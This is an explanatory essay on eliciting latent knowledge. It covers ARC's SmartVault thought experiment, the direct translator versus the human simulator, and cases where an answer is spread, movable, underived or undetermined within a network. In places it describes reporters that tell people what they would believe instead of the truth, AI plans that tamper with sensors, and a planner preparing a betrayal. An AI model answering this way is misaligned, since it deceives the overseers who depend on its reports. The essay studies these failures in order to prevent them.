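# Latent knowledge that no single part of a neural network holds

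## A predictor, a reporter and two ways to answer a question

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that the people asking cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, set out the problem in a December 2021 report. "Latent" means hidden, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the knowledge is hidden from the people who ask. The system may observe the fact directly, or it may only be better at inferring it. In one of the paper's examples, a drone streams its camera picture and laser range readings to a human operator. The operator and the drone's software receive the same data, but the operator cannot interpret the laser points, so the software has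 much better guesses about the size and distance of the objects around the drone.

The problem remains open. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) call it a key problem in AI safety and train models to withhold answers from a less knowledgeable overseer, so that other researchers can practise eliciting what the models know. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system whose safety depends on its honesty, and presents the problem as an objection that the design only partly resolves.

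### The vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary building called the SmartVault to explain the problem. It holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators, the devices that move things in the room. The owner can watch through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them.

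The central part of that system is a predictor, a neural network that uses the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People look at predicted footage and judge whether the outcome is good. Another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage scores well.

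Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the judges can rely only on the footage, which can mislead them. In the version in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, so the predicted footage is the same as if the diamond had never moved. The search procedure can also arrive at such an outcome without a thief, because actions that swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera score just as well as actions that protect the diamond. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because the security system itself might find a plan sophisticated enough to defeat them all.

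Once a screen covers the lens, the footage depends on the screen and no longer on the diamond. It seems that a network that still predicts the footage correctly must have taken the screen into account somewhere in its calculations. This is the intuition behind saying that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, though ARC gives only informal criteria for "knows" and no definition. ARC deliberately asks the predictor a mundane question. Cotra explained, in the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, that people don't need to be able to understand the thief's methods as long as they can understand the outcome, a missing diamond.

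### Activations, probes and the reporter

A neural network turns its input into its output through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Developers can record every activation, but nothing marks a given one as being about diamonds or screens.

Researchers can look for meaning in activations by training a probe, usually a small model, to predict some property from them. They record the activations on inputs whose answers they already know, then fit the probe to predict those answers. The simplest kind of probe takes a weighted sum of activations and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which such probes recovered correct answers from language models whose output was wrong. Activations can therefore carry information that does not appear in the output.

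A reporter is a similar device meant to do more. It uses the predictor's internal values to answer questions in ordinary language. Christiano and colleagues picture it as a second output, or "head", attached to the predictor. The two heads share all the computation used to work out what is happening in the room, and then one draws the footage while the other answers questions.

The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything it does and any tampering is clumsy enough for them to notice. They label each episode, and the reporter is trained to match the labels. The hope is that it will still answer correctly when the plans become too clever for anyone to follow.

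### Bayes nets and inference

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the predictor does internally, which nobody can fully describe for a real network. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a simpler predictor that works by inference in a Bayes net.

A Bayes net is a graph of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying these distributions together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. An example from Stanford CS221's *Bayesian networks*, a set of course notes, has three variables: burglary (B), earthquake (E) and alarm (A). Burglaries and earthquakes happen independently, each with probability 0.05, and the alarm rings exactly when at least one of them occurs. The graph has an arrow from B to A and another from E to A, and the joint probability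 is

P(B, E, A) = p(B) · p(E) · p(A | B, E).

Inference means computing the probabilities of unobserved variables from observed ones. If the alarm rings, three states of the world are possible: a burglary alone (0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475), an earthquake alone (also 0.0475), or both (0.0025). These add up to 0.0975, and the two states with a burglary add up to 0.05, so the probability of a burglary has risen from 5% to about 51%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, only the last two states remain, and the probability of a burglary falls back to 0.0025 / 0.05, or 5%, because the earthquake explains away the alarm.

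The vault example has a similar structure. A picture of a diamond on the camera could mean that a diamond is in front of a working camera or that someone has tampered with the camera. The review article *Bayesian Networks* gives a closely parallel example, in which either fire or tampering could explain a fire alarm. Seeing smoke makes fire more likely and tampering less likely.

You can do inference over three variables by listing all the states and adding up the probabilities of the relevant ones. This is infeasible with thousands of variables, and inference can take a great deal of computation even with shortcuts. Working backwards from an observation to whatever best explains it is hard compared with running a Bayes net forwards, from causes to effects, which only requires drawing a value for each variable in turn, starting at the top.

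### The direct translator and the human simulator

In the vault example, the predictor's net has nodes for the first part of the footage, the actions and the second part of the footage, plus many others that help with prediction. These may range from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the early footage and the actions at their observed values, computes the joint distribution of all the other nodes, and outputs the part that concerns the later footage. If it predicts that the footage will show a diamond because a robber will doctor the camera, that joint distribution must represent the doctoring somewhere.

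Christiano and colleagues model the human labeller as a Bayes net too, but a different one, with nodes for the concepts people use. The questions are about these human nodes, so a reporter needs values for them. It can get those values in two ways.

A direct translator computes the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human net has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator searches the points for the diamond, sets the human node to match, and answers from that node, whatever the camera shows.

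A human simulator copies only the observations from the predictor: the first part of the footage, the actions and the predicted second part. It then runs inference on them in the human net, as a person watching the video would, and answers with the result. It therefore fills in the human nodes with what a person would believe, whereas the direct translator fills them in with what a person should believe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models.

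The problem can arise without any intent to please or deceive, although the name "human simulator" suggests one. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a post written to clear up this confusion, describes the human simulator as one example of a wider class of reporters that work out the answer themselves instead of consulting the predictor. Such a reporter may give the most accurate answer it can, but it fails on hard questions because it learned to reason by training on questions that people could already answer.

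Both reporters match every label in the training data, because people understood every episode in it and their beliefs about what happened were correct. The two therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Their answers differ only when tampering is good enough to fool a person. With a perfect screen over the lens, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the owner relies on the human simulator to check plans, the search procedure can again favour plans that fool the camera. If the labellers make any mistakes in training, the human simulator gets the lower loss, because it reproduces those mistakes.

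Friedl and colleagues formalize this argument as theorems. They replace the human with any evaluation mechanism, and the human simulator with an "evaluation simulator" that gives whatever answer the mechanism would approve. If the evaluator is always right during training but wrong in some situation outside it, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable systems may produce the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. The first result shows only that training can go wrong, not how often it does. The setting is also easier than the vault, because the proofs assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, so no translation is needed.

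### Arguing from the worst case

ARC's report proceeds as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a world in which that training might fail, the builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker looks for a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. One coherent story of failure, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the proposal. The first proposal, training on easy cases, is rejected because it could produce the human simulator.

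The builder next proposes better data. Someone could operate the vault by hand, tamper with it in ways designed to fool other people, and then supply the true labels. This rules out a reporter that imitates a casual viewer, but not one that does the best inference it can in the human net, checking for every trick a person might think of. That reporter also matches the operator's labels, yet it misses an attack that exploits physics no human understands. Christiano and colleagues then let AI assistants improve the humans' understanding, but for each improvement they find a corresponding bad reporter.

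If answers cannot separate the two reporters, something other than answers has to. This is the job of a regularizer, a penalty added in training to favour some models over others that fit the data equally well. Training then minimises the sum

error on the questions + penalty.

When the first term is the same for both reporters, the choice between them depends on the second. A penalty might measure how much information it takes to specify the reporter, or how much computation the reporter performs. The challenge is to find a penalty that is higher for the human simulator than for the direct translator, whatever the predictor looks like inside.

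That last demand is strict, and Christiano defends it in *My research methodology*. Most safety techniques depend on what neural networks happen to learn, which may change as networks grow. A technique that survives every story of how it could fail would not have this dependence, and checking a technique against a story is quicker than testing it on a network. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at perhaps 50%. ARC has since shifted most of its effort to estimating a network's behaviour from its weights.

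Christiano and colleagues agree with critics that no real network is a Bayes net, and they expect a trained model to mix heuristics, deduction and much else. They use the Bayes net as a test case because a predictor could work this way at least in part, so a training method meant to work for any predictor has to handle it. They also doubt that messiness would make honesty easier to train, though it might mean that a method fails only at a larger scale. In their illustration, a method that broke down at a billion parameters in a pure Bayes net might work up to a trillion in a messier network. This is a good reply when a method is claimed to be safe in all cases, but it leaves open how often the failures occur in networks that people actually train, which has to be tested by experiment.

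The case for regularizers also depends on honest answers taking little computation. The human simulator has to do inference across the whole human net to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator, as Christiano and colleagues put it, can simply "look up" the answer. In the easiest case, a single activation would represent the diamond's presence, and reading it would take almost no computation. Their own example is harder, since the translator has to search through every point in space. They add in a footnote that they have no precise way to specify the translating functions, or even to say why such functions should exist. The hope that honest answers take little computation therefore assumes that the predictor's values already contain the answer by the time it has produced its footage, and that a reporter can find it there without redoing the inference.

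## Four ways an answer can be missing from every single variable

A predictor can forecast footage accurately even if no single activation represents whether the diamond is present, and this can happen in four ways. An answer is *spread* if it is a fixed function of many internal values, none of which determines it alone. It is *movable* if the network stores it in different places for different inputs. It is *underived* if it follows from the information in the predictor but the predictor has not computed it. It is *undetermined* if more than one answer fits all the information in the predictor. With enough work, a reporter can recover a spread, movable or underived answer, but no amount of work on the predictor's internals will recover an undetermined one.

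### Spread answers

Suppose a network holds n bits, each of which is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and someone asks whether the number of ones is odd. The answer, called the parity of the bits, is

y = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ,

where ⊕ ("exclusive or", or XOR) gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. If you look at all the bits except one, the hidden bit still decides the answer, and it is as likely to be 0 as 1. The probability that y = 1 therefore stays at exactly 50%, whichever n−1 bits you look at and whatever they are. Ninety-nine bits out of a hundred tell you nothing, and all hundred tell you everything.

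Computing the parity is still easy, because a reporter can keep a running total as it goes through the bits, which takes n−1 XOR steps. But a researcher who searches for the answer one activation at a time will find no trace of it, and a probe that compares a weighted sum with a threshold fails with as few as two bits. The probe must report odd parity when exactly one bit is 1, so its weights w₁ and w₂ must each exceed the threshold t. It must report even parity when the bits are both 0 or both 1, so neither 0 nor w₁ + w₂ can exceed t. This is impossible, because if t is at least 0 and both weights exceed it, their sum does too. A probe with an intermediate layer can find the parity, but it does some of the computation itself.

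The vault predictor that records what is at each position (x, y, z) is easier to read, because some of its values are informative on their own. A reporter can answer "yes, the diamond is in the vault" as soon as it finds one position inside the vault that contains the diamond, but it has to check every position in the vault before answering "no". A room of 10 by 10 by 3 metres has 300 million positions at a resolution of one centimetre. Christiano and colleagues consider predictors with 10¹³ nodes, where answering almost any question might require looking at many nodes.

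At a finer level of description, even the object is no longer one of the variables. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead and that all change by the same simple rules, depending on their neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell to the right and one cell down after four steps. In the example, imaginary scientists don't know the rules and see only the readings of two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this a hundred times as often. They guess that some object travels from A to B, and they train a model to reproduce the readings.

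Suppose the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs what the two sensors record. It reproduces the coincidences, because a glider takes 100 steps to cross 25 cells, but it has variables only for cells. To determine whether a glider caused a particular coincidence, a reporter has to find the five-cell pattern in the grid and check that nothing blocked its path. The scientists, who don't know that a glider consists of five cells, would first have to discover which pattern to look for.

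When the predictor is uncertain, the answer can be spread over many possible histories as well as over the cells within each one. In the Game of Life appendix to ARC's original report, the predictor holds a probability for each complete history of the grid that fits the observations. To find the probability that a certain place contains a glider at a certain time, the direct translator checks every history for the pattern and adds up the probabilities of those that contain it.

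### Movable answers

A reporter can recover an answer spread across several activations by applying the same procedure to those activations every time. This does not work if the answer is held in different activations for different inputs.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for solutions to ELK and received 197 proposals. Some would restrict the reporter to a small, fixed set of activations for each question, in the hope that these would encode the truth but not what a person would believe. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the predictor keeps a list of claims about the world in some internal language. The position of a claim about the diamond may depend on which other facts the predictor identified first, or on details so trivial that the position is practically random. A reporter that always reads the same few entries will therefore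 usually find claims about something else.

A toy version shows how well this can hide an answer. Suppose a network has 1,024 slots, each holding a random bit, and a random ten-bit address that says which slot contains the answer. Each slot is the right one on only one in 1,024 inputs and otherwise agrees with the answer half the time, so it matches the answer on about 50.05% of inputs. Someone who studied the slots one by one would need a great deal of data to notice this. But a reporter that reads the address first needs only eleven bits, ten for the address and one for the slot. To do this, it must be able to choose what to read next based on what it has just read. If the network keeps no address, the reporter has to go through the list until it recognises a claim about the diamond.

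It also has to understand the claim. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. ARC uses this example to reject another family of proposals, which would train reporters to give similar answers whenever the predictor's activations are similar.

The answer can change form as well as location. The contest results mention a predictor that simulates some parts of the Game of Life cell by cell and others as whole gliders, converting gliders into cells when it needs more detail. One region would then have a variable for a glider while the region next to it had only the five cells. A reporter would need a translation for each mode and a way to tell which one applies.

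ARC presents these as worst-case stories, not as findings about trained networks. It concludes from them that a reporter probably has to be allowed to choose what it reads. But a dishonest reporter can use that freedom too, and may stop reading as soon as it can tell what a person would believe.

### Underived answers

Suppose the list of claims gives the coordinates of the diamond and of the vault's walls, but does not include the claim that the diamond is in the vault. The camera's picture depends on where the diamond is relative to the lens, so a model that predicts the footage may not need to compare the diamond's position with the walls. If the vault is box-shaped, checking whether the diamond is inside takes six comparisons, two for each of x, y and z. Christiano and colleagues mention a similar case in passing, a reporter that determines whether there is a diamond in the room by testing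 whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal.

This resembles the parity example, and the categories overlap. If a network stores n bits and never combines them, their parity is both spread and underived. "Spread" describes where the information is, while "underived" describes what the predictor has done with it. There is no obvious limit on how much computation an underived answer might still need. Six comparisons are trivial, but a network that stores the product of two large primes also holds everything needed to identify the primes. Finding them might take far longer than predicting the footage did.

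Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside in their formal treatment of ELK. They note that one agent may get more out of a world model than another, for instance because it has more computing power, but then assume that every agent uses its model optimally. Under that assumption, no answer is ever left underived. Real networks have a limited number of steps for each prediction, so they cannot satisfy the assumption in general.

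An answer can be underived even if the question is about a variable in the predictor's own Bayes net. The predictor in ARC's vault example computes the joint distribution of all its nodes, which is more than it needs for the footage. A more economical method, known as variable elimination, gets rid of the other nodes one at a time by summing over their possible values. Take the chain

a → B → D → O,

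where a is the sequence of actions, B is whether a barrier drops in time to stop the thief, D is whether the diamond is still present, and O is whether the camera shows a diamond. Each of B, D and O is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the probabilities are:

- P(B=1 | a) = 0.3
- P(D=1 | B=1) = 0.9 and P(D=1 | B=0) = 0.2
- P(O=1 | D=1) = 0.95 and P(O=1 | D=0) = 0.5

The last number means that the camera shows a diamond half the time even when the real one has gone, perhaps because the thief left a fake. To predict the footage, the network can sum out D first. For each value b of the barrier variable, it computes the probability that the camera shows a diamond:

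τ(b) = P(D=1 | b) · P(O=1 | D=1) + P(D=0 | b) · P(O=1 | D=0)

τ(1) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905

τ(0) = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59

D has now dropped out of the calculation, and only B is left to sum over:

P(O=1 | a) = 0.3 × 0.905 + 0.7 × 0.59 = 0.6845.

The prediction is exactly right, but the network never computes the probability that the diamond is present, which is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. If it had summed out B first, it would have computed 0.41 as an intermediate value, and the next step, 0.41 × 0.95 + 0.59 × 0.5, would have given the same 0.6845. Whether the network ever computes the answer can therefore depend on the order of its sums.

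The first calculation does not contain the answer, although τ(0) and the probability that the diamond has gone are, by coincidence, both 0.59. Under a different sequence of actions, for which the barrier drops in time with probability 0.5, the probability that the diamond has gone falls to 0.45, while τ(0) remains 0.59.

As long as the network keeps the original probabilities, a reporter can redo the sum in the other order and get 0.41, so the answer is only underived. The reporter can also give the owner the probability that the diamond is there if the camera shows one, which is 0.41 × 0.95 / 0.6845, or about 57%. The extra work is a few multiplications in this chain, but in a large net it could mean running much of the inference again.

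### Undetermined answers

Now suppose the network never had the probabilities involving D, and instead learned P(B=1 | a) and the two values of τ directly from footage alone. Its predictions are the same as before for every sequence of actions, so nothing in its training pushes it to split τ into a part about the diamond and a part about the camera.

A reporter that is asked about the diamond has to make that split itself, and there is more than one way to do it. The original numbers give P(D=1 | a) = 0.41. But the reporter could also assume that the camera is always right (O = D). Then P(D=1 | B=1) is 0.905, P(D=1 | B=0) is 0.59, and P(D=1 | a) is 0.6845. Both versions predict the footage equally well, but footage of a diamond means a 57% chance that the diamond is there in the first version and a 100% chance in the second.

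Many possibilities besides these two fit what the network has learned. Even if we assume that the camera is more likely to show a diamond when there is one, P(D=1 | a) could be anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.76. At the low end, the camera never misses the real diamond but shows one 59% of the time when the diamond is gone. At the high end, it never shows a false diamond but misses the real one 9.5% of the time.

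The diamond is either in the vault or not. A reporter that had data from another source on how often thieves leave fakes could combine it with the network's numbers to give a sensible estimate. But the part of the estimate about the diamond would then come from the reporter's own data, which ELK was meant to avoid depending on.

This causes trouble for definitions of honesty. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the most probable value according to the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. Before any footage comes in, the first split gives a probability of 0.41 that the diamond is there, so the honest answer is that it has gone. Under the second split, the honest answer is that it is there. The definition requires the agent's model to contain the variable in question, and Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be when nothing in the model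 corresponds to that variable. Christiano and colleagues face the same problem. They describe translation as two steps, first from the predictor's variables to the reality behind them, then from that reality to human concepts. The first step does not single out the diamond if it starts from τ alone.

They also describe a possible larger-scale case in which an AI makes long-term forecasts using unfamiliar principles about memes and sociology and never refers to what individual people believe or want. They think one could still translate the principles into predictions about individuals, in which case answers about those people would merely be underived. The τ example suggests that this depends on how much the principles leave out. If many different sets of individuals would fit their summary of a population, the forecasts alone are not enough to identify the real set.

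More observations narrow the choice. Suppose there is a second camera with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first camera's once we know whether the diamond is there. The probability that both show a diamond is 0.41 × 0.95² + 0.59 × 0.5², or about 51.8%. A network that applied τ to each camera separately would get 0.3 × 0.905² + 0.7 × 0.59², or about 48.9%. To predict the two cameras jointly, the network has to represent something they share besides the barrier. D is the natural candidate, although a table of joint outcomes for each value of B would predict them equally well.

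Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when two models that make the same predictions must share a hidden variable. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had popularised the worry that they need not share any. In their setting, two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between these with a hidden variable, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know its value. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. Alice wants to be sure that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

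They prove that she can be sure exactly when her variable also satisfies a second condition, redundancy, which requires that X₁ alone and X₂ alone each determine it. Everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable. If each of them determines Alice's variable, it is one of the things they have in common, so Bob's variable must determine it too. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable has to be a function of each.

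The temperature of a gas roughly satisfies both conditions. You can estimate it precisely from any one part of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed states of well-separated parts tell you almost nothing about each other. The theorem allows for small errors like these. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side is more common in each. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the result of the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

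With two cameras that are almost always right, the diamond's presence would come close to meeting both conditions. Any predictor with a hidden variable that explains why the cameras agree would then hold the answer, at least approximately. Good tampering destroys the redundancy, because a camera can show a diamond after the theft, so its image no longer determines whether the diamond is there. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the situations ELK is about. The answer may still be present without it, but accurate predictions no longer ensure that. Wentworth and Lorell think that different minds largely converge on the same concepts in practice. They cite the apparent human concepts inside current networks and the success of merging separately trained networks.

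### A predictor that stops tracking the room

*Is ELK enough?*, a post based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes a "lazy" predictor that stops tracking the diamond partway through a plan. The plan permanently replaces every sensor's readings with those it would have given if the AI had done nothing. After that, the real diamond has no effect on any footage. An efficient predictor could therefore stop tracking it and use its one diamond variable to represent the diamond in the false footage, which behaves as the real one would have in an undisturbed room.

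A direct translator that reads this variable will answer that the diamond is in the vault, even if the plan later removes it. Unlike in the chain example, where summing out D left no variable for the diamond, a variable remains here but now stands for something else, so a reporter that translates it as before gives a confident wrong answer.

Whether the true answer is underived or undetermined depends on what else the predictor retains. The post stipulates that the plan contains all the information needed to find the diamond. If the network still has a usable model of how actions move real objects, a reporter could find out where the diamond went by applying that model to the real room, which is the simulation the predictor skipped. If the network has no such model for rooms behind falsified sensors, its contents are equally consistent with different fates of the diamond, so the reporter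 can't determine which one occurred.

The post suggests asking instead whether someone has tampered with the sensors. The answer should still be available, because the predictor can safely stop tracking the diamond only if it has registered that the tampering is permanent. A second plan builds a "child" AI that is smarter than the predictor, so the predictor cannot foresee the child's actions. It can still foresee that the sensors will go on showing an undisturbed room, much as you can predict that you will lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen without predicting his moves. The predictor might then never work out whether any tampering takes place, and the owner would have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors.

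In each of these cases, some question would expose the problem, but the owner has to think of that question in advance. The post argues only that lazy predictors are efficient and make perfect predictions, not that they are likely. This is enough for a worst-case objection.

One commenter replied that an AI that does not know where the diamond went cannot use that knowledge against its owner. The post's author answered that the planner, which chooses the actions, may be separate from the predictor and could prepare a betrayal that the predictor has not worked out. The commenter then described a design in which the planner, predictor and reporter share most of their layers, so the reporter can use whatever the planner has computed. The author agreed that the examples would not really apply to such a system, and concluded that the post is in effect a hardness result for ELK when the reporter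 has no access to the planner.

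## Whether a model knows an answer it has not worked out

If the predictor has never compared the diamond's coordinates with those of the walls, and the owner asks whether the diamond is inside the vault, the reporter might answer "the predictor doesn't know." Whether that answer is true depends on whether "know" covers a fact the predictor could work out with six comparisons. The difficulty of ELK as a whole also depends on what "know" means, because the reporter is supposed to pass on whatever the predictor knows.

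### ARC's informal criteria

Christiano and colleagues don't expect to have a formal definition of knowledge until someone solves the problem. In the meantime they list features that a convincing counterexample should have. Suppose a reporter gives answer A when another answer, A′, is better. The case that the model knew better is strong if:

- the question is unambiguously about something in the real world, which they call Z, and A and A′ are very different answers to it;
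- Z has observable effects that people roughly understand;
- the AI understands how people talk about Z, and would answer correctly where people can work out Z themselves, if doing so lowered its loss;
- the best possible predictions depend on Z;
- some feature of the AI's computation robustly tracks Z, and this tracking causes the lower loss;
- on the input in question, that same feature gives the AI a much lower loss than it would have had if A were the better answer.

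They say that none of these is necessary for knowledge, and that they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary network. In a later discussion, Christiano said more briefly that a model knows the value of X when it behaves differently depending on X to get a lower loss.

The tracking criterion matters most here. An answer spread across many variables can meet it. If the predictor has a variable for every position in the room, those variables together track the diamond, and the predicted footage would be wrong if they didn't. An answer that moves between slots can also meet the criterion, as long as the network itself finds the right slot and uses what is there, because the criterion doesn't require the feature to stay in one place.

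Parity is less clear. Suppose a network stores n bits because each one helps it predict something. Their parity is a function of the activations, but only the individual bits lower the loss. You can't isolate the parity by experiment, because changing it means changing at least one bit, which would affect the loss anyway. Whether the network knows the parity depends on whether a "feature of the computation" can be any function of the activations or has to be something the network computes and uses.

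The same ambiguity arises when a model has not worked out an answer. The footage depends on the diamond's coordinates, so the coordinates track the diamond and lower the loss. If any function of the coordinates counts as a feature, the predictor knows that the diamond is inside the walls. But by that standard it also knows the prime factors of any product it uses, however long they would take to find. If only quantities it has computed count, it knows neither. Christiano concedes that the definition is not precise, but thinks the unclear cases mainly affect attempts to prove ELK impossible. Existing proposals for solving ELK already fail in cases where the model obviously knows the answer.

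Even an undetermined answer can meet the tracking criterion. Take the network that learned only P(B=1 | a) and the two values of τ from footage. If the original numbers describe the real vault, the probability that the diamond is still there is

P(D=1 | a) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(B=1 | a),

so it rises and falls exactly with the network's estimate for the barrier. That estimate improves the predicted footage only because the barrier affects the diamond, so the tracking does lower the loss. But nothing in the network fixes the numbers 0.2 and 0.7. The correlation is a fact about the vault, and a reporter that sees only the network can't recover it.

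### Three levels of difficulty

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, started from the point that a solution to ELK needs some argument that the reporter's computation is limited. If a correct translation could require any amount of computation, there would be no tractable way to find it. Demski described three levels of knowledge, with level 3 making the reporter's job hardest.

At level 3, the predictor knows everything that can be inferred from a full record of its computation. If the predictor knows how some dominoes are arranged, the reporter has to know how they will fall. Any answer that can be inferred this way counts as known even if the predictor has not worked it out, including the prime factors. This is the cautious choice, because the danger lies in facts that the AI knows and people don't, but it may require a reporter that takes too much compute to run.

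Level 2 requires the knowledge to be usable. Demski imagines a book that explains "SuperSort", a sorting algorithm faster than any real one. Someone who owns the book can look up the algorithm when they need it, so in a practical sense they know how to write it, while someone who owns only an encrypted copy does not. On this view, knowing something means that a computationally close version of you can report it.

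Demski's provisional way of making this precise is called L-knowledge. Consider programs that read the record of the predictor's computation and output two bits. One bit indicates whether the program can answer the question in this situation, and the other gives the answer. If K is the program's length and T its running time, the predictor has L-knowledge of the answer when some such program can answer and

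K + log T < L.

A program of length 6 that runs for 8 steps has a total of 6 + log₂ 8 = 9, so the predictor has 9-knowledge of the answer. It also has 10-knowledge and 31-knowledge, and it might have 8-knowledge if a shorter or faster program exists. The answer's score is the lowest L for which the predictor has L-knowledge of it. This example comes from a later discussion of the definition and lets the total equal L, whereas Demski's inequality is strict.

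This makes knowledge a matter of degree. Most people know 2 × 4 immediately, need a minute for 26 × 37, and could describe how to factor a 2,048-bit number but would never finish by hand. As the numbers grow, no sharp boundary separates the multiplication you know from the multiplication you could merely work out. An answer the model has not worked out likewise has a score, and anyone who wants a yes or no has to choose a cutoff.

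The choice is harder because running time enters the score only as a logarithm, so even long computations add little. Taking the parity of 1,000 bits adds about 10 to the score. Going through 10¹³ nodes one at a time adds only about 43, the same as making the program 43 bits longer. Factoring a 2,048-bit product by trying every possible divisor could take about 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and add 1,024. L-knowledge therefore separates feasible searches from infeasible ones, but it hardly distinguishes a reporter that reads one activation from one that reads ten trillion.

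Without the bit that lets a program decline to answer, the predictor would know an answer only if a program could get it right in every situation. Requiring a correct answer in just one situation would be too weak a test, because one of two tiny programs, "always yes" and "always no", would pass it. Even with the extra bit, a program can cheat by recognising a single situation, giving a memorised answer there and declining everywhere else. Demski notes that this caps the score at a level that depends on how hard the situation is to recognise.

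The loophole shows that the score doesn't separate what the network contributes from what the program contributes. Demski's definition requires the program to be right whenever it answers, so a program that is right 95% of the time doesn't count. If we relaxed this and asked for probabilities, a program could contain the numbers 0.2 and 0.7 and use them to convert the barrier estimate into the right probability for the diamond. Those numbers would take up only a few bits, but they are exactly the information missing from the network that is needed to determine the answer.

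Demski cares about L-knowledge mainly because it might cover whatever an AI can use against its owner. An AI's plans rely on X if its actions would differ in worlds where X is different. Demski conjectures that an AI that can make such plans also has L-knowledge of X for some fairly low L. If so, a reporter that revealed all such knowledge would expose any fact that a harmful plan depended on. But even if the conjecture is true, a program with low L may be very hard to find.

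Level 1 is meant to help with finding it, and requires the predictor to also know that it knows. Someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons, but whose predictions all match ordinary chemistry, has the chemical knowledge at level 2 but may lack it at level 1. Demski argues that deception requires level 1, because an AI can deceive you only if it knows that a close version of itself could tell you the truth. A predictor that has never compared the diamond's position with the walls would usually not meet level 1, so a solution restricted to that level could rule out deception and still leave the owner without an answer. Demski had no formal definition of level 1.

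### A limit on the reporter's work

Christiano replied to Demski that a direct translator may have to grow without limit as predictors grow, but that it need not grow faster than they do. If a predictor knows only the facts it uses to lower its loss, there is some hope that

cost of the reporter ≤ cost of the part of the predictor that uses the fact + a term for the human's model.

The last term depends only on how people represent the world, so it does not change as predictors get bigger. The intuition is that, at worst, a reporter could repeat the part of the prediction that depends on the fact and then translate the result into human concepts.

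A later critic, who pictures both the human and the predictor as networks of questions, objects that this limit applies only to information the predictor explicitly represents. In the critic's example, the owner would still want to know how the diamond's position compares with the walls, even if the predictor does not explicitly represent the result. Further calculations of this kind can be arbitrarily long, and an endless number of questions might require them.

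The critic's example is too easy to break the limit, because people already have a concept of being inside a room and the six comparisons can go into the term for the human's model. The prime factors are a better test, and there it matters whether the limit is on the reporter's length or its running time. The definition of a prime factor is short, so it adds little to the length. But applying the definition might take far longer than predicting the footage did, so the limit fails for running time if the owner is entitled to the factors. Christiano's definition avoids this by counting the factors as knowledge only if the predictor uses them. Similarly, if the predictor uses only the appearance of an encrypted message in the vault to predict the footage, a reporter that can't decrypt the message isn't leaving out anything the predictor knows.

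The critic also points out a problem with this solution. Once a screen covers the camera, what happens to the diamond may not affect the footage. A predictor that kept tracking the diamond would then not "know" where it was, because the tracking would no longer lower its loss. That seems to exclude the fact that ELK was supposed to reveal.

Christiano and colleagues have a partial answer. They require the reporter to tell people only whether their ordinary explanation for what they see is right, for example that the camera shows a diamond because there is one in front of it. The reporter doesn't have to describe the alternative, and may even say that the picture came about by chance. Since the screen affects the footage, the owner can still learn that the picture doesn't come from the diamond. The definition therefore covers the question about tampering, but it may still not cover where the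 diamond went.

The critic accepts that an owner can ask only so many questions, and that a reporter for a fixed, finite list of them could be good enough. The work needed to answer a question is also bounded if people can break it down into simpler ones until they reach answers that the predictor already holds. Adding up the work for each step gives an upper limit, though it may be a very loose one.

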